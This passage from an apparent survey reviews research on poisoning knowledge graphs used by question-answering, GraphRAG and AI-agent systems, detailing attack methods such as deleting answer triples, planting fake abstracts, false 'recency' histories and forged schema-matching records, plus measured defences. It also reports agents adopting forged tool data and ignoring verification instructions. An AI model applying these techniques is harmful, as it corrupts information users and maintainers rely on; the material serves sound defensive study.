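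These rates don't carry over directly to Zhao and colleagues' attack. When Wang and colleagues planted only links between existing entities, the only kind that Zhao and colleagues allow, the consistency check found 28.7 per cent of them instead of 3.3. Wang and colleagues also took their links from a KGE model's top candidates, which should help the links pass a TransE check, whereas Zhao and colleagues didn't use a plausibility score. Detectors would therefore probably catch a larger share of Zhao and colleagues' triples, particularly the random bridges. On the other hand, a quarter of a million false triples are much easier to notice than 20.

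Both attacks also have GPT-4 pick five believable wrong answers, and they succeed if the system adopts any of them. For Ana, either Porto or Madrid would count as a success. The results therefore show how easily false triples can make a system answer wrongly, but not whether an attacker could make it give one specific answer that the graph's validators would resist.

The experiments also don't measure side effects, because the researchers poisoned each question's extract separately. In a shared graph, (Chile, official language, Dutch) would affect every question about Chile's languages, and more people could notice the error.

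### Attacks that only delete

An attacker can also change an answer without adding anything false. In *LoSA*, Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues (2025) attacked MST5, a system that translates a question into SPARQL, the standard query language for web-based graphs. It returns whatever the query finds, without using a language model to judge whether the evidence is credible.

The attacker obtains the query for the target question and runs it to get the answer. They then collect the triples that contain both the answer and one of the query's relations, delete up to a fixed number of them, and ask the question again. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a question about who the daughter of the person who discovered radium is. The answer is Irène Joliot-Curie, so the attacker would delete triples that connect her to Marie Curie.

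Deleting a true triple can produce a false answer as well as a blank one. If a question asks for a country's longest river and the attacker deletes the triple that gives that river's length, the query returns the second longest. Pokharel and colleagues found that the attack worked mostly on complex questions, including ones that rank things, combine several conditions or follow family and organisational ties, and that simple factual questions were less vulnerable.

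They started with 486 questions and kept 208. They removed questions without a valid query and answer, and questions whose answers were dates, numbers or other values instead of entities. They ran the attack on DBpedia and Wikidata. The table shows how often, in per cent, the system gave a different, non-empty answer.

| Triples deleted, at most | DBpedia | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.9 | 9.8 |
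| 5 | 31.1 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 33.3 | 11.4 |
| 9 | 25.6 | 9.9 |
| 11 | 23.1 | 8.9 |

Success fell after seven deletions because the system more often found no answer. If blank answers also count as successes, the attack succeeded on about 70 per cent of the DBpedia questions and 60 per cent of the Wikidata ones. So on Wikidata, deletion mainly led to blank answers rather than wrong ones. Pokharel and colleagues attribute the difference between the two graphs mostly to Wikidata's greater redundancy, which leaves other triples to answer from, but they didn't test this separately.

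Their definition of success is also loose. Marie Curie had two daughters, and if deleting Irène's triples made the system answer with her sister Ève, the changed answer would apparently count as a success even though it is true.

The researchers measured stealth by side effects. After up to seven deletions per target, the system's F1 on questions that nobody had attacked was still 0.978, which shows that users asking other questions would be unlikely to notice. Three measures of how central each entity is in the graph also barely changed, but this result is less useful. DBpedia has about 1.3 billion triples, so deleting seven would hardly move a graph-wide average whether or not a maintainer could spot the gap. Pokharel and colleagues didn't run a detector either.

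A detector that examines triples would have found nothing, because every triple left in the graph is as true as before. A validator would have to look for missing triples. A SHACL schema can require every river to have a length, which would expose a deleted length but not a deleted child, since nobody can say in advance how many children a person should have. A KGE model might flag a deleted triple for restoration if the triple still scored highly. The most direct safeguards are a log of edits, which would show the deletion, and restrictions on who may delete. Zhao and colleagues limited their attacker to additions because of such restrictions.

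Deletion near the answer also harms systems that use language models. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed evidence from questions' graphs in four ways, without an attacker, and compared each system's answers to the same question with and without the missing triples. They tested trained question-answering models, prompting methods, agents that explore a graph step by step, and plain language models. Losing triples at or next to the answer, where LoSA's attacker deletes them, did the most damage. Losing triples around the question's own entity often made no difference and sometimes improved the answers, perhaps because it removed distractions.

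One way to cope with added and deleted triples is to make the answering system depend less on the graph. The system in *Don't Worry About Quality* checks whether the retrieved triples are sufficient and turns to text when they aren't. Its accuracy stayed nearly constant when the researchers spread errors across the graph. In *DMI-RAG*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) train the language model itself on corrupted graphs. They treat added triples, deleted triples and altered relations as separate attacks, and argue that a defence against only one doesn't protect against the other two. With 30 per cent of the graph corrupted, the share of exactly right answers fell from 46.2 to 39.8 per cent for their model and from 38.2 to 19.5 per cent for a model with ordinary training. The work is a conference poster that gives few details of the test, and corrupting 30 per cent of a graph is very different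 from placing 20 triples on the path to one answer.

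## Planted text that an extractor turns into false facts

ROAR's attacker inserts triples directly into the cyber-threat graph. In several later attacks, the attacker instead writes ordinary text, from which the graph-building software extracts false triples.

### How an extractor writes a triple

An extractor finds the entities in a text and the relations between them, and records each relation as a triple. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, used one that works in fixed steps. A program called PubTator marks every drug, gene and disease in a medical paper's abstract. A grammar parser picks out the words that connect two marked entities in a sentence, and a prepared table translates those words into a relation, such as "treatment". If the table has no entry for the words, the extractor skips them. If different sentences give different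 relations for the same pair, the extractor keeps the most common one.

Any triple that comes out of this process should pass a type check, because the extractor links only seven kinds of pair, such as drug and disease, and takes every relation from its own table. An attacker who submitted triples directly might misname a relation or put the entities in the wrong order, but the victim's software handles those details when the attacker plants text instead. A web page stating that Ana was born in Porto becomes (Ana, born in, Porto), which is already in the graph's format.

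GraphRAG systems extract facts more loosely. They split documents into chunks, a language model lists the entities and relations in each chunk, and the software merges the lists into one graph. Microsoft's system, also called GraphRAG, then sorts closely connected entities into communities and has the language model summarise each one. For a question about particular entities, it runs a local search, which fetches the entities whose descriptions most resemble the question, along with their relations, community summaries and source chunks. For broad questions, it runs a global search over the summaries. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GraphRAG under Fire* that the entities and relations in such a graph are just text. Without a fixed list of classes and relations, a type check has little to compare a triple with.

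### One fake abstract among 3.8 million

Yang and colleagues built a graph of 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes from 3,818,528 abstracts. Researchers use graphs like this to look for new uses of existing drugs. A KGE model scores every drug as a possible treatment for a disease and ranks them. In the attack, called Scorpius, the attacker wants a chosen drug to rank high for a chosen disease. The attacker can add a single abstract, for example by posting a paper on a preprint server, which publishes articles before peer review.

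The researchers first tested whether one triple could be enough to raise a drug's ranking. When they linked each drug directly to its disease and retrained the model, the share of drugs in the top ten rose from 1.9 to 64.3 per cent, and the share in first place rose from 0.3 to 48.2 per cent. To test whether extractors would accept crude fakes, they swapped the names of an unconnected drug and disease into real abstracts and ran four extractors on the results. Each extractor linked at least 30 per cent of the 2,000 pairs. When the researchers randomly replaced 60 per cent of the words, which made the abstracts close to gibberish, the extractors still linked at least 20 per cent.

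A direct link between the drug and the disease might attract suspicion, so Scorpius also considers indirect ones. It collects 20 entities around the drug and 20 around the disease, and lists every possible link among them. It drops links that the graph already contains, and those whose combination of entity types and relation never occurs in the graph. The second rule works like ROAR's category test. Scorpius then gives each remaining link two scores:

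- influence (i), an estimate of how much the link would help the target's score after retraining, which uses second derivatives of the training loss as CRIAGE does
- concealment (c), which is the link's own plausibility score

It converts each score into a probability over all the candidates and multiplies the two:

probability of choosing a link = (eⁱ / sum of eⁱ over all candidates) × (eᶜ / sum of eᶜ over all candidates)

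Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the best link is the one with the highest i + c. A link that scores one point lower on plausibility is still the better choice if its influence is more than one point higher.

When the attacker knows the defender, a validator that removes suspicious links after extraction, Scorpius sets the probability of every link the defender would reject to zero and chooses the best remaining link.

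To get the link into the graph, the attacker finds a real sentence from which the extractor has already extracted the desired relation and swaps in the new names. ChatGPT writes an abstract around this sentence. BioBART, a biomedical language model, then rewrites parts of the abstract but keeps the words the extractor needs.

In the main test, one abstract moved 71.3 per cent of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. This figure seems to count only pairs that began in the top 1,000, which is the top 6 per cent of drugs. That would explain why it is higher than the 64.3 per cent for direct links, the supposed upper limit. The 400 test pairs combined the 80 drugs mentioned most often in the literature with random diseases. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote in separate tests, so the main test was probably a hard one for the attacker.

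The extractor's voting rule may be part of the reason. One sentence determines the relation between a pair that no other paper mentions, but a single abstract is outvoted when hundreds of papers mention the pair.

### What stopped Scorpius

Yang and colleagues ran the defender at three levels of strictness. The drugs still rose sharply in the rankings at the low and medium levels, but much less at the high level. Yang and colleagues don't say in the main text which level the 71.3 per cent figure belongs to.

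The result at the high level matters because the paper's final rule for choosing a link excludes any link the defender rejects. If the researchers used that rule throughout, a strict check held back an attacker who knew exactly which links it would accept. However, the strict defender also removed many real links and made the rankings worse. Xi and colleagues' filter had the same drawback.

Screening the text of the papers with GPT-4 worked less well. Even at a stringent setting, 78.2 per cent of the fakes passed, and human readers could not easily tell them from real abstracts. A graph built from preprints was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers, and larger and more varied graphs were harder to attack. Neither defence checked for evidence that the study in the abstract had taken place. A trial registry could supply that evidence for some claims, however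 the abstract was worded.

### Competing relations that mislead several questions

Liang and colleagues started with PoisonedRAG, an existing attack that plants a wrong answer to each target question in the documents. It was designed for plain retrieval, where a language model reads the passages most similar to the question, and it worked less well against GraphRAG. The table shows the percentage of target questions that each system got wrong under PoisonedRAG and under GRAGPoison, the researchers' own attack.

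| Questions | PoisonedRAG on plain retrieval | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GRAGPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4 | 57.6 | 89.2 |
| Geography | 71.6 | 59.3 | 76.1 |
| Medicine | 69.5 | 58.9 | 75.8 |
| Cyber-security | 97.4 | 68.4 | 96.4 |

Liang and colleagues give two reasons for the drop between the first two columns. When a chunk contains both the true text and the planted text, the extracting model tends to extract the true version. When GraphRAG chooses which relations to retrieve, it favours those whose entities have many connections, so an isolated false entity ranks low. Both steps act somewhat like validators, though they weren't designed to be.

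GRAGPoison's attacker has a list of target questions but cannot see the documents or the graph. A language model breaks each question into steps and guesses which relations the answer depends on. Two of the paper's sample questions are how to detect the malware Stuxnet and how to mitigate it. Both depend on a triple recording that Stuxnet uses DLL injection, a way of running code inside another program. The attacker adds a competing triple that links Stuxnet to a different technique, which can spoil both answers. To limit the amount of planted text, the attacker picks the relation that affects the most questions, removes those questions from the list, and repeats until none is left. Each poisoned relation affected between 2.3 and 3.4 questions on average.

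GraphRAG favours well-connected entities, so GRAGPoison also plants five supporting entities around each false tail and links them to both ends of the competing triple. Liang and colleagues report that going from no supporting entities to three raised success by 40 to 60 per cent, the largest effect of any single part of the attack.

The paper mistakenly claims that GRAGPoison needs "68% less poisoning text". On the geography questions, GRAGPoison used 104.7 tokens per question and PoisonedRAG used 154.2, so GRAGPoison needed 68 per cent as much text, or 32 per cent less.

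The success rates also need caution, because these tests count any wrong answer as a success, which would include questions that GraphRAG would have got wrong without an attack. In a separate test, the attacker had to produce a specific wrong answer, and GRAGPoison succeeded on 73.8 to 95.0 per cent of questions. The paper lists the same four rates for PoisonedRAG in both tests, although they define success differently, so at least one set is doubtful.

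### Explaining the true fact away

The competing triple doesn't remove the true one, so GraphRAG may retrieve both, and the language model may detect the conflict. The planted text therefore dates the false fact after the true one, states that the true one no longer holds and gives a reason for the change. Liang and colleagues measured how much each of these elements, and two others, contributed by removing them one at a time. With all of them in place, the attack succeeded on 88.5 per cent of questions on average. In this test the attacker knew the part of the graph behind each question.

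| Element removed | Average loss (points) | Largest loss on one set of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the false fact is newer | 18.3 | 32.9 (cyber-security) |
| Reason for the change | 11.6 | 23.5 (cyber-security) |
| Statement that the true fact no longer holds | 7.0 | 10.7 (medicine) |
| Choice of a false tail similar to the true one | 5.2 | 7.4 (geography) |
| Spreading the texts over different chunks | 4.2 | 7.8 (medicine) |

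The claim of recency mattered most. It uses dates after the language model's training data ends, so the model learned nothing about that period that could contradict it. In Zhao and colleagues' attack on KG-RAG, knowledge from training seems to have protected some answers. The claim mattered least on the medical questions, where removing it made a difference of only 4.9 points, perhaps because people don't expect most medical relations to change from year to year.

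### Labels for the source

Liang and colleagues tried several defences. Rephrasing the question lowered attack success by at most 2.9 points, and letting the language model draw on its own knowledge lowered it by at most 5.8. Generating three answers and comparing the reasoning stopped about a tenth of the attacks on geography and medicine and none of those on cyber-security. Detecting planted text written by GPT-4o by its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, worked no better than chance.

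The remaining defence used the source of the text, whereas the others worked on the question, the wording or the answer. The researchers gave every passage a trustworthiness score, 5 out of 5 for clean text and 3 out of 5 for planted text. On MuSiQue, this cut the attack's success rate from 89.2 to 45.7 per cent, far more than any other defence did.

The researchers assigned the scores knowing which passages they had planted, so the test does not measure whether a maintainer could label sources correctly. Even with correct labels, the attack succeeded on nearly half the questions. A score of 3 is a mild warning, however, and a maintainer could exclude low-scoring sources before extraction instead of leaving the language model to weigh them. The test covered one set of questions, and the attacker did not adapt to the labels.

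When a text's label depends on where it was published, an attacker can get a higher score only by placing the text on a source that the maintainer trusts, which is harder than writing a convincing paragraph.

### A false history around a true fact

*KEPo*, short for Knowledge Evolution Poison (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), bases its attack on change over time. The attacker can put questions to a GraphRAG system and plant text on sites that its crawler reads, but cannot see inside the system. The attacker first asks the target question and gets the normal answer. A language model then writes a short invented history. It starts with a made-up earlier state, moves to the true fact and ends with the attacker's false fact, dated to the day of the attack.

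Suppose the target is Ana's citizenship. The planted text would correctly describe her as a citizen of Portugal, then add invented events that leave her a citizen of Spain only. Because the text repeats the true fact, the extractor attaches the false triple to entities the graph already connects with the question. A system that retrieves the true fact is then likely to retrieve the false one with it.

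Chen and colleagues support the design with a measure of how surprising a text Y is to a reader who already has the text X:

surprise(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in Y, and p is the probability that a language model gives Y after X. Suppose a bare false claim has 10 tokens and a probability of 10⁻²⁰ given the true fact. Its surprise is 10², or 100. If 10 tokens of invented history come before the claim, have a probability of 10⁻¹², and make the claim almost certain, the whole text has 20 tokens and a surprise of 10^0.6, or about 4.

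Much of the improvement doesn't depend on the argument's assumption that the invented history is more probable than the bare claim. If both had a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the surprise would still fall from 100 to 10, because the formula averages over twice as many tokens. Any filter based on average surprise has this weakness, since an attacker can dilute a strange claim with predictable sentences.

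Chen and colleagues compared KEPo with GRAGPoison, PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, a refinement of PoisonedRAG. They tested the attacks on Microsoft's GraphRAG system and two others, LightRAG and HippoRAG 2. An attack counted as a success only if the system gave the attacker's chosen answer. The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, over three sets of questions.

| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
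|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7 | 18.7 | 10.7 | 31.7 |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1 | 57.8 | 49.1 | 65.3 |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 61.7 |

All four attacks did about equally well on plain retrieval. Extraction weakened all of them, but it weakened KEPo least. Global search was harder to poison because a short text hardly changes the summary of a large community. KEPo's success rate in global search on MuSiQue was only 10.3 per cent, slightly below CorruptRAG's.

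Chen and colleagues also counted success only on questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, which Liang and colleagues' definition does not require. For local search on GraphRAG, this lowered KEPo's success rate from 72.2 to 63.1 per cent. Linking the planted texts for several questions into a larger false community added only about one percentage point.

Much of the attack's success depended on the invented history. On one set of questions, with LightRAG's local search, removing the part before the true fact lowered the success rate from 63.3 to 45.4 per cent. Removing the part between the true fact and the false one lowered it to 46.5 per cent, and removing both parts lowered it to 36.6 per cent.

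Three standard defences each lowered KEPo's success by less than one point. One rephrased the question. The other two dealt with commands hidden in retrieved text, but KEPo's text reads like news and contains no commands.

### Recency as a cover story

GRAGPoison and KEPo both exploit a knowledge graph's need to replace old facts with newer ones. Presidents, employers and citizenships change, and a system that always kept the older fact would soon be full of outdated triples like (Biden, presidentOf, USA). Preferring the newer fact is a sensible way to settle a conflict, and the language models in these systems seem to do it without an explicit rule. An attacker can therefore prepare for the conflict check by presenting the false fact as an update.

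Recording each document's arrival date doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker usually publishes after the true source did, so the planted text really is newer. Yang and colleagues would like to add publication dates to their framework because they expect new topics to attract more poisoning. Dates could help a defender watch those topics more closely, but settling conflicts in favour of the latest paper would help the attacker.

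Yang and colleagues' extractor settles conflicts by vote instead. A single claim to be more recent would lose to a large body of older papers, but so would a true discovery until enough papers had repeated it. An attacker with a larger budget could also add more documents.

A validator could block more planted triples by applying different rules depending on whether a relation can change. A person's birthplace never changes, so the validator could refuse to replace Lisbon with Porto even if the new triple has a later date. Like a limit of one birthplace per person, this rule protects only birthplaces already in the graph. For relations that can change, such as citizenship, the validator could hold a conflicting triple until an independent source confirmed it. This would delay true updates, but the attacker would have to plant a second source that looked unconnected to the first.

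Liang, Chen, Yang and their colleagues didn't test a check of this kind, or any defence that removes relations that contradict each other. Their results therefore don't show how well such checks would work, whether or not the attacker knows about them. Liang and colleagues discuss methods that reconcile conflicting passages in plain retrieval, such as answering from each passage separately and then combining the answers. They argue that these methods don't carry over directly, because GraphRAG gives the language model a mix of entities, relations, summaries and chunks.

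### Small edits to trusted pages

In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker changes a few words in sources the system already uses, such as Wikipedia pages, instead of adding documents. A label like the ones Liang and colleagues tested would give the edited passage the same score as the page it is on.

Wen and colleagues describe two attacks. The targeted one aims to change the answer to a particular question. The attacker takes the question's main entity and scores each community that contains it:

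vulnerability = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + length of summary)

D measures how many connections the entity has in the community, and C measures how often it lies on the shortest route between other entities. The score is high when the entity dominates a community with a short summary, where a few edits change much of what the language model will read. The attacker then collects the text chunks linked to the entity and its immediate neighbours, ranks them and has GPT-4o rewrite the top ones. The attack succeeded on 55.8 per cent of questions with one chunk rewritten, 81.3 per cent with two and 91.2 per cent with three. Rewriting more chunks added little.

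The attack succeeded 93.1 per cent of the time on *The Little Prince*, 89.5 on Wikipedia's page about the 2007–2008 financial crisis and 91.2 on its page about Japan's asset price bubble. PoisonedRAG's success rates were between 68.9 and 71.5 per cent. Each document had only 20 to 30 questions, so one answer changes a rate by three to five points. It is unclear how much the attacker must know. Wen and colleagues state that the attacker has no access to the finished graph, but computing the vulnerability score requires the graph's communities. An attacker could get an approximate copy of the graph by running the same software on the same public text. Chen and colleagues left this attack out of their comparison because they think it requires white-box access to the database.

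The other attack aims to spoil answers in general and doesn't need to state anything false. An extractor uses pronouns and phrases such as "the president" to tell when several mentions refer to one entity. The attacker makes these references slightly vaguer, so that the extractor splits one entity into several or loses the relations between them. Changing 60 of a stated 134,072 words in Wikipedia's page on the Russo-Ukrainian war left only 28 per cent of the relations in the graph built by Microsoft's system. Accuracy on questions fell from 95 to 50 per cent with that system and from 90 to 45 per cent with LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms, without regard to references, lowered accuracy only to 85 per cent with both.

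The accuracy figures may rest on only 20 questions, since all of them are multiples of 5 per cent. In that case, the drop from 95 to 50 per cent is nine answers. The study also reports no comparison between two graphs built from the same unedited text. Language models don't extract the same triples every time, so some of the lost relations may have nothing to do with the edits. On one benchmark, Betz and colleagues found that most of the apparent damage also appeared in a control of this kind. The synonym test is a partial control, and it suggests that most of the fall in accuracy is real.

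The reported figure of under 0.05 per cent of the text changed also looks too low. The study lists *The Little Prince* at 94,496 words, but the English translation has about 17,000, so the totals are probably counts of characters. The share of words changed would then be several times larger, though still well under 1 per cent for the general attack. The widely quoted figure of 48 words for the targeted attack is the minimum for one book, and the average was 155 words for that book and more than 320 for each Wikipedia page.

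Wen and colleagues tried to detect poisoned passages from both attacks with a perplexity filter and a language model trained by example. The best F1 was 0.13 for the targeted attack and 0.11 for the general one, out of a possible 1. Both detectors check one passage at a time, and each edited passage reads normally.

A third detector, which measures how much a chunk's meaning has changed from the original, scored 0.07 on the general attack. A maintainer who has the original doesn't need to measure meaning, because a word-by-word comparison would reveal every edit, and Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages. It is harder to tell 60 malicious changes from ordinary copy-editing. A maintainer could first measure how much two extractions from the same text normally differ, then extract triples from both versions and look for entities that have split or lost most of their relations.

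## False records in a software graph queried by AI agents

In GraphRAG, the extractor or the retrieval step can drop a planted fact before it reaches the language model. An AI agent that queries a graph database directly has no such filter. *Oracle Poisoning*, which Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues published in May 2026, tests how such agents respond when some of the graph's records are false.

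The graph in the study has about 42 million nodes and describes a company's software. Nodes represent things like functions, classes and packages, and edges record which function calls which, or which project depends on which package. Nodes also have properties, named values such as the reviewer of a function. Each property works like a triple whose tail is a value. Agents query the graph through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data.

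The attacker needs write access to the graph. Anyone who could log in and query it had that access, because all the agents' sessions shared one database connection without separate permissions for each user. An outsider would have to trick one of these users into running a query, or tamper with the software that fills the graph. The attacker doesn't touch the model, its instructions or its tools. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues judged from public documentation that four other code-analysis products share at least some of these weaknesses, but they didn't attack them.

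### Records that fit the schema

The attacker first uses ordinary read queries to learn which types of node and edge the graph contains, how its names are formed and what agents are likely to ask. The false records then copy these types and the naming style. A "calls" edge between two invented functions would pass a type check, because the relation links functions to functions. A plausibility check could not score the edge, because both functions are new to the graph. The researchers ran neither check.

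Their main test concerned SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and an insecure program runs them. One protection is to clean the input before it reaches the database. The researchers added three linked functions to the graph: one that received a user's request, one that cleaned it, and one that passed it to the database. The cleaning function did not exist in the company's code. Before the addition, the agent found no matching records and answered that it couldn't confirm any cleaning. Afterwards, it followed the links between the functions and concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated".

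That conclusion follows from the records, so Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues describe the agent's reasoning as correct. The weak point is the unstated assumption that a function recorded in the graph also exists in the code.

The first query had found no trace of the receiving function either, so this test doesn't show whether a false record can displace a true one. Another attack comes closer to showing this. The researchers added a fake release of a real internal package with a very high version number. The agent had previously reported the right version, but now named the fake one as the latest. As in GRAGPoison and KEPo, the attack worked by making the false fact appear newer.

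Five of the six attacks added 19 nodes to the live graph, and the researchers later deleted them all. The sixth changes the properties of an existing node. The paper's abstract lists it among the attacks on the live graph, but according to the ethics statement, the researchers modified no production data. So the evidence for the sixth attack seems to come from tests outside the live graph.

### Nine models and one question

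In the main experiment, the researchers gave each model a tool for querying the graph and asked whether the function was protected against SQL injection, with instructions to answer yes or no and justify the answer briefly. The models chose to call the tool, which returned the same three false records whatever the query. The researchers ran 30 trials on each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. Results were essentially the same when the tool queried a real database containing the false records. The package attack succeeded in all 270 of its trials.

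All 269 trials used the same question about the same three records. Repeating a question 30 times shows that a model answers it consistently, but not how often the model would accept false records about other things. The paper gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 88 to 100 per cent for each model, which covers only the uncertainty in how the model answers this one question.

Two members of the research team rated the answers as trusting, sceptical or mixed, and agreed on 94 per cent. They then counted a mixed answer as trusting if it accepted the false claim with caveats. This reclassified six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers. Without the change, its acceptance rate would be 80 per cent, and the total would be 263 out of 269.

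The wording of the question made a much larger difference. When the researchers asked three of the models to analyse the function's security in general, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false claim in 3.3 per cent of trials, GPT-5-mini in 6.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55.2 per cent. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest that models hedge when they don't have to give a verdict. They also consider yes-or-no questions the most common way to use such agents, but give no usage data. The lower rates don't show that the models detected the forgery, because a cautious answer could avoid the "trusting" category without doing so.

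For some models, the way the data arrived also mattered. GPT-5.1 never accepted the false claim when the researchers pasted the records into the message, but always accepted it when the same records came from a tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o accepted it almost every time either way.

A naming prefix complicates the results with pasted text. In some runs, the false records shared a prefix that identified them as part of a security test, so that the researchers could find and delete them. The paper's tables show that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the false claim in all 20 trials with the prefix and in none without it. This contradicts the paper's description of the prefix as a minor cue for scepticism. The 269 main trials are unaffected because they did not use the prefix.

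Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently. The closest test is by Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models factual questions and a web search tool, and replaced the right answers in the search results with plausible wrong ones. On average, the models adopted the wrong answer 68 per cent of the time. Four newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, did so about half the time on a subset of the questions. These four adopted the wrong answer 33 to 40 per cent of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

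None of these were yes-or-no questions, so agents can adopt false data without a leading question. The rates are well below 100 per cent and suggest that the newer models resist somewhat better but are still not safe. Yang and colleagues also found that, for some tools, how false data is delivered affects how often models adopt it. Six models adopted false calculations 40.2 per cent of the time when a code-running tool returned them, but only 1.8 per cent when the user supplied the same numbers. For search results, the method of delivery made almost no difference.

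### How good a forgery has to be

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues made four versions of the false records and tested them on three models, using the tool and the yes-or-no question. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model accepted the false claim. Each model had 30 trials at the competent level and about 20 at the others.

| Forgery | What the records looked like | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
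|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Suspicious names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic | Reasonable names, but a visible mistake such as the wrong file type | 31.6 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Competent | Correct naming style and a reference to a known security standard | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expert | As above, with records of reviews, tests and audits | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The claim was equally false at every level, and only its presentation changed. The models in effect checked its form, so they rejected crude forgeries and accepted good ones. The competent version both removed the visible mistake and added the security reference, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The table is also inconsistent with the paper's stated rule of counting only clearly trusting answers, under which Claude Sonnet 4.6 should score 80 per cent at the competent level, not 100.

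Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in search results. Models adopted plausible wrong answers 68 per cent of the time, made-up names and impossible values 36.9 per cent of the time, and answers taken from an unrelated question 12.6 per cent of the time. The unrelated answers were often of the wrong type, such as a number where the question asked for a person, so the models seem to apply a rough type check of their own.

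Supporting records, all added by the same attacker through the same graph, also helped the forgery. With the records pasted as text, Gemini 2.5 Pro never accepted the claim from one false record alone. It accepted the claim in 53.3 per cent of trials when the attacker added false records of a code review and a penetration test, and in 80 per cent with two more.

The researchers also planted examples of insecure code, presented as the company's usual practice, to get agents to copy them, but this attack mostly failed. In ten trials each, three models accepted the examples between 0 and 20 per cent of the time. The models recognised the code as dangerous from their training, whatever the graph recorded about it. These records came from the same source as the fake cleaning function, so the models rejected them for their content, not their origin.

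An agent can use general security knowledge to recognize bad code, but not to tell whether one company's program contains a particular function. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, found a similar division among security agents that read false articles about software vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected all three false claims about well-known vulnerabilities. It accepted seven of eight about vulnerabilities that became public after its training, and rejected the eighth using specific knowledge of the software, although an older model had accepted that claim. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the agent has evidence, in front of it or from training, that could refute a claim. However, they categorized the claims partly by whether the models had accepted them, which partly explains why the results fit their explanation so well.

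### Changing an existing record

An attacker can also leave the graph's nodes and edges alone and change a property. In the sixth attack, the attacker gives a real function false values indicating that it handles input safely and has passed a security review. Everything else about the function, including its name and connections, is authentic.

The researchers showed three models the altered properties as text, in 30 trials each. All three accepted the claim in every valid trial. The researchers then added a snapshot from before the change, in which the security fields were empty or negative. GPT-5-mini accepted the claim in 28 of 29 valid trials, and the other two models accepted it every time.

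The models had no way to tell the false update from a true one, because a genuine repair would produce exactly the same two snapshots. Developers routinely fix functions and update their records, and a human reader could not have told the difference either. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues had no human comparison group and acknowledge that people might trust the same data.

History was more useful against new nodes. When the cleaning function was missing from an earlier snapshot, agents flagged it as a recent and suspicious addition. The paper doesn't report how often this happened or test how often agents would flag a genuine new function. Most recent additions to a growing codebase are genuine, so a check that flags everything new would produce many false alarms.

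### Asking the agent to be more careful

The table sorts the defences that the researchers tested or recommended. Most are internal checks, although the agent can also draw on what it learned in training. Read-only access controls who may write but doesn't validate what they write.

| Defence | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Graph history | Internal | Exposed new nodes, but not changed properties |
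| Warnings in the agent's instructions | Internal | No measurable effect |
| General request to reconsider | Internal | Flagged false and genuine records equally often |
| Request to reconsider a named record | Internal | Flagged 96.7 to 100% of false records, with false alarms untested |
| Searching the source code as well | External | Acceptance fell from 100% to between 0 and 25% |
| Read-only access to the graph | Access control | Blocks changes made through the agents' tools |

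In the general request to reconsider, the researchers asked the model to review its first answer critically and consider whether any of its evidence might be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then raised doubts about 100 per cent of the false records, GPT-5-mini about 96.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 73.3 per cent. They raised doubts about genuine records at exactly the same rates. The value of an alarm depends on the ratio of the two rates:

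odds of forgery after an alarm = odds before × (share of false records flagged / share of genuine records flagged)

Here the ratio is 1 for every model, so a flagged record is no more likely to be false than any other. If one record in a thousand is false, then one flagged record in a thousand is false.

The more specific request named the cleaning function and asked whether an attacker could have added it. When asked this about records that came from a tool, the three models caught the forgery in 96.7 to 100 per cent of trials. But someone has to suspect the right record before asking. The paper also reports no false-alarm rate for this version, so the models may have been agreeing with the suggestion rather than detecting the forgery. This is a serious gap because the models readily doubted genuine records after the general request.

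Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that telling agents in advance to verify what their tools return had no effect. The models acknowledged the instruction in their reasoning, then accepted the false records anyway. Yang and colleagues found small effects across six models. Telling the models to check conflicting search results with further searches lowered their adoption of wrong answers from 75.4 to 70 per cent, and did not reduce accuracy when the results were correct. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge lowered adoption further, to 67.6 per cent, but reduced accuracy on correct results by about three points.

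Park and colleagues had much better results with a similar instruction, which lowered adoption from 100 per cent to about zero in all five challenges they tried. Their agents could read the source code of the program they were examining, so they had a reliable source to use when they set a doubtful claim aside. The agents in the main *Oracle Poisoning* experiment could consult only the poisoned graph, so an instruction to verify could do little.

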